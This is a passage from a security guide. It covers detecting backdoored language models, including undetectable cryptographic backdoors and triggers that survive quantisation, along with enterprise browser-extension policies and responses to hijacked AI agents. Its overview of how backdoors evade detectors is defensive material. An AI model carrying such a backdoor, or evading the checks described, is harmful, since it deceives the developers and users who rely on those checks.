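*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a model without access to its weights by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it as prompts and checking whether a trigger appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) checks for suspicious inputs while the model is in use.

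| Method | What it needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner from Microsoft | The model's files | 36 of 41 backdoored models, as cited by Khilar | None |
| Weight comparison by Khilar | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | A correct trigger token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Output-to-input loops | Only the ability to send prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models |
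| Functional attribution | Access to the model's internals | Ranks a triggered input above a clean one about 99% of the time | Depends on where the user sets the threshold |

These figures come from different models and backdoors, so they don't show which method is best. Six clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of clean models would still have about a 9% chance of clearing all six.

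Running the loops for more rounds raises the chance of both finding a trigger and raising a false alarm. If each round were independent, 100 rounds would find a trigger in a backdoored model about 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean one about 16% of the time. In practice, results varied a lot between models, and both false alarms came from Llama 3.2. As with malicious extensions, most alarms will be false if backdoored models are rare.

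A developer can reject or investigate a model based on a detector's warning. A clean result is much weaker evidence, especially if the attacker could have tested the model against the same detector.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can evade every efficient detector, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

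One of their constructions works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the attacker's private key can create such an input, so a tester without the key could send prompts for years without finding the backdoor. A tester who can read the model's weights might notice the added check.

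The researchers also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses its starting random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single layer of random features, and assumes that certain mathematical problems, some involving high-dimensional lattices, have no efficient solution.

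*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deeper networks. The weights of the altered and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution, so a detector could barely tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. But the network's first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses the input, its later layers must neither shrink nor magnify differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Unlike a trigger phrase, the backdoor lets the attacker change an input greatly while the model's output stays almost the same.

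The language models in browsers don't meet these conditions, so neither proof about weights applies to them directly. The proofs do show that no general method can rule out tampering in every possible neural network.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result about a common kind of attack, in which the attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. These labels mark some inputs as triggers. If training on them teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training on a similar set of examples. The attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

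Kaneko's result requires the defender to have the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor. After an attack, a company might find such inputs in its logs. A developer deciding whether to install a new model doesn't have them, so the result doesn't help with that decision.

### An acceptance test for a model update

Developers still need a way to decide whether to accept a new version of a model. If the summariser's model has an update, for example, the developer could test it as follows.

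1. **Check the origin.** Verify the signature and the signer's identity, and compare the new bill of materials with the old one. An unfamiliar dataset or base model needs an explanation.
2. **Compare the small files line by line.** The chat template and configuration are short enough to read. A new condition in the template that looks for a particular phrase is a reason to reject the update.
3. **Run 300 fixed prompts through both versions.** Use the exact quantised files, in the browser, with random variation turned off. The prompts should include ordinary articles, login pages, invoices, other languages and pages with hidden instructions.
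4. **Compare what should stay the same.** A better model will word its summaries differently, so an exact text comparison is useless. A script can check that each summary contains no web address, name or amount that is missing from the page, and that it doesn't tell the user to do anything.
5. **Run the same prompts on the full-size original.** If only the quantised version adds links or tool calls, someone may have designed the model to misbehave after quantisation. A faulty conversion could also be responsible, but the developer should reject the file in either case.
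6. **Read the suspicious answers and a random sample of the rest.** The developer should decide beforehand which results mean rejection, and keep the old version in case problems appear later.

Testing each version with the same prompts makes the results comparable, but an attacker who knows the prompts can train the model to pass. The developer should keep the prompts private and replace some of them for each test.

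Developers whose extensions use Gemini Nano have to rely mainly on the test messages suggested earlier, because they can't get the full-size weights or hold back Chrome's updates.

The test is good at finding frequent faults but not rare ones. If a model misbehaves on 1% of ordinary pages, the chance that 300 randomly chosen pages all look normal is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If it misbehaves on one page in 10,000, that chance is 97%. The *AGENTQ* model would have failed on the first prompt, because its four-bit version misbehaved every time.

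A backdoor with a secret trigger would almost certainly pass a test of 300 prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 different four-token phrases. Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, which helps a scanner, but the prompts are very unlikely to contain even part of the trigger by chance.

The developer should therefore assume that an accepted model could still produce a harmful answer, and limit what that answer can do. The summariser can display its output as plain text, with no clickable links, and avoid using it to choose a web address or start an action. With these limits, a backdoor could still make a summary false or misleading, but it couldn't send the user's data anywhere by itself.

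## Managing extensions and models across an organisation

A developer can examine one extension and its model closely, but an administrator may be responsible for hundreds of extensions on thousands of computers, along with the agents and models in the browsers. Most of the available controls are policies, which are settings that the organisation manages centrally and ordinary users can't change.

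### Inventory and coverage

The administrator should start by listing every extension with its identifier, version, permissions, users and method of installation. Blocking extensions before this list exists will break tools that people need. Google's Admin console has a usage report that lists extensions and their permissions (Rafa, 2026, *Managing Extensions via Chrome Enterprise Core*). For other browsers, Red Canary suggests Osquery, a tool for querying the state of many computers at once. Red Canary also advises removing extensions nobody needs, so that new ones are easier to notice.

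The inventory should cover agents and models too. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, recommends recording which employees run agents and what those agents are authorised to use. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents. The administrator also needs to know which browsers have downloaded a model and which extensions include their own.

According to Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*, user policies follow an employee's work account to any device but don't apply when the employee signs in with a personal account. Browser policies apply on every computer where the organisation has enrolled Chrome, even if nobody signs in. If the organisation enrols all company computers and blocks unmanaged browsers, employees can't avoid its policies on those computers simply by switching accounts or browsers.

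| Policy | Browsers | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| ExtensionSettings | Chrome, Edge, Firefox | Which extensions users can install, and limits on each one |
| ExtensionUnpublishedAvailability | Chrome | Whether extensions keep running after they leave the store |
| ExtensionUpdate | Firefox | Whether extensions update automatically |
| GeminiSettings | Chrome | Whether Gemini is available in the browser |
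| GeminiActOnWebSettings | Chrome | Whether Gemini can act on websites |
| RemoteDebuggingAllowed | Chrome, Edge | Whether outside programs can control the browser through remote debugging |
| GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings | Chrome, Edge | Whether the browser downloads its local language model |
| GenerativeAI | Firefox | Which generative AI features are available |

### Block by default, then approve by name

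Administrators manage extensions in all three browsers mainly through the ExtensionSettings policy. Its "*" entry sets the default, and other entries set rules for individual extensions by ID. The following Chrome policy blocks every extension except the page summariser.

```json
{
  "*": {
    "installation_mode": "blocked",
    "blocked_install_message": "Request a review at it.firm.example"
  },
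  "kbnmcpoaeddjflghkbnmcpoaeddjflgh": {
    "installation_mode": "allowed",
    "blocked_permissions": ["debugger", "nativeMessaging", "proxy"],
    "runtime_blocked_hosts": [
      "*://login.firm.example",
      "*://payroll.firm.example",
      "*://claude.ai"
    ]
  }
}
```

The "allowed" mode lets users install an extension, while "force_installed" installs it for them and prevents them from removing it. Chrome can also show a button for requesting a blocked extension, which gives users an alternative to bypassing the block.

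The example puts the limits in the summariser's own entry because limits set only under "*" may not apply to an approved extension with its own entry. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* describes the "*" entry as the default for extensions without their own configuration. Mozilla, however, explains that Firefox's default list of protected sites still applies to an extension with its own entry, unless that entry has a site list, which replaces the default list.

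### Limits on permissions and sites

If an extension requires a permission listed under "blocked_permissions", users can't install it, and a copy they already have stops loading. If the permission is optional, the extension still installs, but Chrome denies its request for that permission. Administrators can use the list to guard against updates that add permissions without a prompt. For example, if "proxy" is blocked, an update that requires it would stop the extension from loading instead of giving it control of the user's traffic.

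The list covers API permissions only, so the administrator has to restrict access to websites separately, under "runtime_blocked_hosts". According to Chromium's *Extension Settings Full Description*, an extension can't inject scripts, read or change cookies, or watch or alter requests on a protected site. Chrome accepts 100 entries and discards the rest, so one pattern for all of a company's subdomains is better than a long list of pages.

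Sign-in pages, payroll, cloud administration and AI chat sites belong on this list. Listing the chat sites would have stopped Urban VPN's extension from copying conversations there and kept LayerX's test extension out of claude.ai. Password managers and agent extensions may need exceptions, which the administrator can add under "runtime_allowed_hosts" in each extension's own entry. In Firefox, "restricted_domains" sets another list, which applies to every extension.

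The site limits also apply to an agent that runs as an extension, so they can block it from the payroll site. They don't restrict an agent built into the browser.

### Approval lists, permissions and risk scores

Administrators can decide which extensions to allow by name, by permission or by a risk score from a security vendor. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a setting that automatically disables extensions whose risk score from Spin.AI or LayerX exceeds a chosen threshold. Google planned to release the setting gradually, starting with Chrome 148.

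| Method | Unfamiliar fake AI assistant | Approved extension adds a powerful permission | Approved extension turns malicious within its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by name | Blocks it until someone approves it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Blocked permissions | Blocks it only if it requires a listed permission | Stops it from loading if the permission is on the list | Allows it |
| Risk score | Blocks it if the score is high enough | Depends on whether the vendor raises the score | Depends on whether the vendor notices |

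Google's release notes give no accuracy figures for the scores. ModHeader's reputation score of 95 out of 100 is a reason to be wary of relying on them, but one case doesn't show how often scores fail. The research detectors described earlier raised many false alarms, which is broader evidence for caution, though a commercial score may use other information.

False alarms disrupt work when the browser automatically disables every extension that a score flags. Suppose employees use 500 different extensions, five of them malicious, and the score flags 80% of the malicious ones and 5% of the rest. The browser would disable four malicious extensions and about 25 harmless ones. Someone who relied on one of the harmless extensions would probably ask the administrator to raise the threshold.

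Before turning on automatic blocking, an administrator can ask the vendor how it scored known cases, such as Urban VPN Proxy and Clean Master, on the day before researchers exposed them. A score that rose only afterwards reflects known malware rather than predicting it. Until a vendor can show better results, administrators should allow only extensions approved by name, use permission limits to restrict which ones can be approved, and use scores to help choose which to review first.

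Chrome can also block whole store categories, such as games. This leaves fewer requests to review, but the category is a weak indicator of risk because the publisher chooses it.

### Separate profiles for agents

Borah advises administrators to assume that someone will hijack the agent, to work out the worst it could do, and then to remove any access it doesn't need. He would keep email, cloud consoles and source code out of profiles that run agents.

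In Chrome, an organisation can do this by giving employees a second work account for agent tasks. The administrator places these accounts in their own organisational unit, a group that shares policies, and approves only the agent extension there. The GeminiActOnWebSettings policy can likewise allow Chrome's built-in agent in this unit and block it elsewhere.

The second account also needs narrower access to company systems. If an employee opens their usual mailbox in the agent's profile, the agent can read it, and the separate profile no longer protects it. Keeping the accounts separate prevents some of the tasks people most want from an agent, such as sorting their inbox. A team that needs such a task could give the agent a shared mailbox containing only the relevant messages.

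Administrators also need to consider agents outside the browser. Google's *Chrome 144 release summary* explains that users can now start a remote debugging server from a page inside Chrome, without restarting the browser. Setting RemoteDebuggingAllowed to false prevents this. Administrators should also block the "debugger" permission, because an extension with that permission can control tabs without the server.

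### Local models

If an organisation has no use for Gemini Nano, the simplest choice is to disable it with the Chrome policy described earlier. If the organisation keeps the model, the administrator should plan for the download. If 10,000 computers each download the 4.27-gigabyte GPU version, they transfer about 42.7 terabytes, and each full replacement of the model transfers a similar amount.

Gemini Nano can change even when an administrator has turned off Chrome updates. Google's *Manage Chrome updates (Chrome Enterprise Core)* warns that browser components continue to update in that case. An organisation that tests its tools against Gemini Nano should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model's version changes.

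These policies don't cover models that an extension downloads for itself. Before approving such an extension, a reviewer should confirm that it makes the revision and hash checks described earlier.

### What a seven-day delay would achieve

Delaying updates gives other people time to discover a malicious version. How much this helps depends on how quickly browsers would otherwise install it. Riley (2025), in *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it*, found that the source code for Chrome 139 sets a five-hour interval between update checks. Firefox checks every 24 hours.

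The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- All 10,000 browsers have the extension.
- The malicious version is available for 24 hours.
- The browsers' check times are spread evenly over the interval, and every check succeeds.
- In the first table, every browser stays open and installs the update immediately after the check.

After *t* hours, the number of Chrome browsers with the malicious version is 10,000 × *t*/5, up to a maximum of 10,000. For Firefox, the divisor is 24 instead of 5.

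| Time since release | Chrome browsers affected | Firefox browsers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 417 |
| 5 hours | 10,000 | 2,083 |
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A check by Ctrl.blog roughly fits the Firefox model, though it covered only six computers, too few to test the model properly. Nine hours after the password manager LastPass released a security fix, one of the six had installed it. The model would predict about two.

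Office computers are not always on, so suppose employees open 8,500 of the 10,000 Chrome browsers during the day. Chrome also checks for updates at startup, so assume each of these browsers finds the update. Chrome installs it only when the extension is idle, which we assume happens in 95% of them. The update then affects 8,500 × 0.95, or 8,075, browsers. On a public holiday with only 1,000 browsers open, it would affect 950.

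With a seven-day delay, none of the browsers installs the malicious version if someone removes it from the queue during that time. A system that releases every version after seven days would still deliver the malware, even if the store had withdrawn it on the first day. Before each release, the system should confirm that the store still offers the version and that nobody has reported it.

### What the delay costs

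The same waiting period also delays security fixes. If a fix reveals a flaw to attackers on the day it appears, waiting seven days leaves 10,000 browsers exposed for 70,000 browser-days in total. The harm depends on how likely an attack is, which is hard to know in advance. The next table assumes two such fixes a year and counts a browser compromised by a malicious update the same as one compromised through an unpatched flaw. It leaves out the few hours of exposure under immediate updates.

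| Daily chance of attack on an exposed browser | Browsers lost to the delay each year | Yearly chance of a malicious update at which the delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 14 | About 1 in 580 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 140 | About 1 in 58 |

The last column shows the number of browsers lost to the delay divided by the 8,075 that a malicious update would reach on a working day. If the true chance of a malicious update is higher than this figure, the delay prevents more harm than it causes.

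The organisation can improve this trade-off by letting security fixes skip the queue after a reviewer has compared the code with the previous version. If the review takes one day, exposure falls from 70,000 browser-days to 10,000. The reviewer can't rely on the publisher's description, because an attacker who has taken over the store account could call a malicious version an urgent fix.

A delay helps only if other people discover the harm before it ends. It achieves almost nothing against a publisher who waits years before doing harm, as the operator of ShadyPanda did. Urban VPN's chat collection ran for 159 days before Koi exposed it, so waiting a week would have reduced an organisation's exposure to 152 days, or by about 4%. A delay also can't hold back instructions that an extension downloads from a server.

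### Building the delay

Neither Google's nor Mozilla's documentation describes a setting that delays extension updates by a set period, such as seven days. The closest feature in Chrome is version pinning, which keeps an extension at a chosen version. Google's *Pin Chrome app or extension updates* limits pinning to extensions that the organisation force-installs, and some store extensions don't support it. Rafa lists pinning in a guide for Windows, Mac, Linux and ChromeOS, but Google's instructions give version requirements only for ChromeOS, so administrators should test it on each system they use.

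Pinning is also an awkward way to delay updates, because an administrator can keep the current version or move to the latest one but can't choose a version in between. If a publisher releases an update every three days, the version the administrator moves to will be at most three days old.

A true seven-day delay in Chrome therefore needs a self-hosted update server. The server copies each new package from the store and waits seven days before listing it in the update manifest, the file Chrome reads to find the current version. In ExtensionSettings, the administrator enters the server's address under "update_url" and sets "override_update_url" to true. Without the second setting, Chrome uses the company's server only for the first installation and gets later updates from the address in the extension's own manifest, normally the store's.

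Self-hosting extensions creates another target, because whoever controls the server decides which versions employees receive. Google's *Getting started* advises against self-hosting because it can be less secure than the store. Hosting unmodified copies of packages reduces this risk, since they keep their developer proof.

In Firefox, the administrator can turn off ExtensionUpdate and distribute chosen versions. Mozilla's *Enterprise distribution* recommends signed packages, including for private extensions that aren't in the public store. Edge accepts most of Chrome's ExtensionSettings fields, but an administrator should confirm on a test machine that later updates come from the company's server.

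A small organisation may not have the staff to run such a server. It will probably gain more from approving fewer extensions and limiting the sites they can reach.

### Monitoring extensions and agents

Red Canary recommends alerts for new extensions with risky permissions and for updates that change an extension's permissions or scripts. It also suggests looking for extensions whose names resemble those of approved products. For example, an organisation that has approved Dark Reader would want to know about "Dark Theme – Dark Reader for Chrome", an imitation that researchers later reported as malicious.

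These alerts miss harmful code that needs no change to the manifest. According to its release notes, Google planned a preview for Chrome 148 that reports when extensions inject code into pages or read data from them. teiss' *Managing browser extension exploits* (2026) suggests watching for bursts of browser traffic while the user is idle, but ModHeader's staggered uploads would have been hard to find this way.

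Administrators should also check that the policies still apply. Since Chrome 144, managed browsers on Windows have had stronger protection against malware that edits sensitive settings, which is how the forced installations described earlier were carried out. Chrome can also report when local settings override company policies on an employee's own computer.

Agents are harder to monitor because they use the employee's real session, so an attack may produce no unusual login. Borah recommends logging every prompt, every tool call and the data each call returns, and establishing a baseline of normal use. In one test he describes, a user approved a plan and the agent then visited a domain that wasn't in it. Comparing visited sites with the approved plan would have caught this.

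According to Berschadski, Chrome's built-in agent keeps a work log in the tab where it operates, and the browser's history marks background pages that the agent opened. These records help investigators reconstruct a task but don't show whether a confirmation email was genuine or who wrote an instruction, so investigators also need the audit logs of the mail, file and code services.

Full agent logs can contain private messages, customer records and passwords. The organisation should restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period, or the logs will become another valuable target.

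### Why removal from the store may not be enough

Removing an extension from the store stops new downloads, but installed copies keep running until Chrome receives an instruction to disable them. Google sends that instruction immediately only for malware.

Developers can also withdraw their own extensions. In *Archiving an Extension*, Isherwood (2022) asked what would happen to an extension's 1,000 remaining users, and Simeon Vincent replied that their copies would continue to work. Chrome warns users about withdrawn extensions but lets them hide the warning and keep the extension (Google, *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page*).

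An administrator can set ExtensionUnpublishedAvailability to 1, which disables extensions no longer published in the store. Tenable's *2.3.7 Ensure 'Control availability of extensions unpublished on the Chrome Web Store'* lists exceptions, including unpacked extensions, self-hosted extensions that the organisation force-installs, and all version-pinned extensions. An organisation that delays updates by self-hosting or pinning extensions therefore loses this protection for them and has to watch for store removals itself.

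### Responding to a compromised extension

When a report names an extension in the inventory, the response team should save its identifier, version and package, and preserve the relevant logs. This should take minutes and must not delay the first step.

1. **Remove the extension.** In Chrome and Edge, setting its mode to "removed" uninstalls it and blocks reinstallation. Firefox's "blocked" mode does both. If a thief hijacked the publisher's account and a clean version is available, "minimum_version_required" can instead disable every older version. Pinning an earlier version is unreliable because ChromeOS, for instance, keeps the newer one in ordinary user sessions. If malware installed the extension, the team has to treat the whole computer as compromised.
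2. **End sessions.** The team should sign affected users out through each service's administration page, starting with the company's login system and email. Clearing cookies in the browser doesn't cancel a copy that the attacker has already taken. This step follows removal because the extension could otherwise steal the new session as soon as the user signed in again. Some sites now tie sessions to one device through a Chrome feature called Device Bound Session Credentials, which makes stolen cookies much harder to use elsewhere.
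3. **Revoke tokens and replace secrets.** Signing a user out may leave OAuth grants and API keys working. The team should revoke any that the extension could have read or created, and change passwords that users typed while it was active. If it could read AI chats, the team should search them for pasted keys, customer data and password reset links.
4. **Review what the agent did.** Investigators should compare the agent's log with the user's requests from the date the extension arrived. They should look for sent messages, shared files, purchases, new mail-forwarding rules, new OAuth grants and scheduled tasks. Each of these can remain after the extension has gone, so someone has to reverse it separately. The agent's saved memory may also contain false information that the extension planted.
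5. **Check synced and unmanaged devices.** Chrome may have copied the extension to an employee's other computers through sync before the store removed it. Company policies should remove it from profiles that use a work account, once those computers are online. On a personal profile, the employee has to uninstall it by hand, and the team should ask for confirmation. It should also end sessions on those devices, because an employee may have opened company accounts there.

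Red Canary would approve the extension again only if the organisation still needs it, the publisher has publicly explained the compromise, and a new version has removed the malicious code. Users should then remove the old copy before installing the new version, because updating can leave the malicious version's request rules in place.
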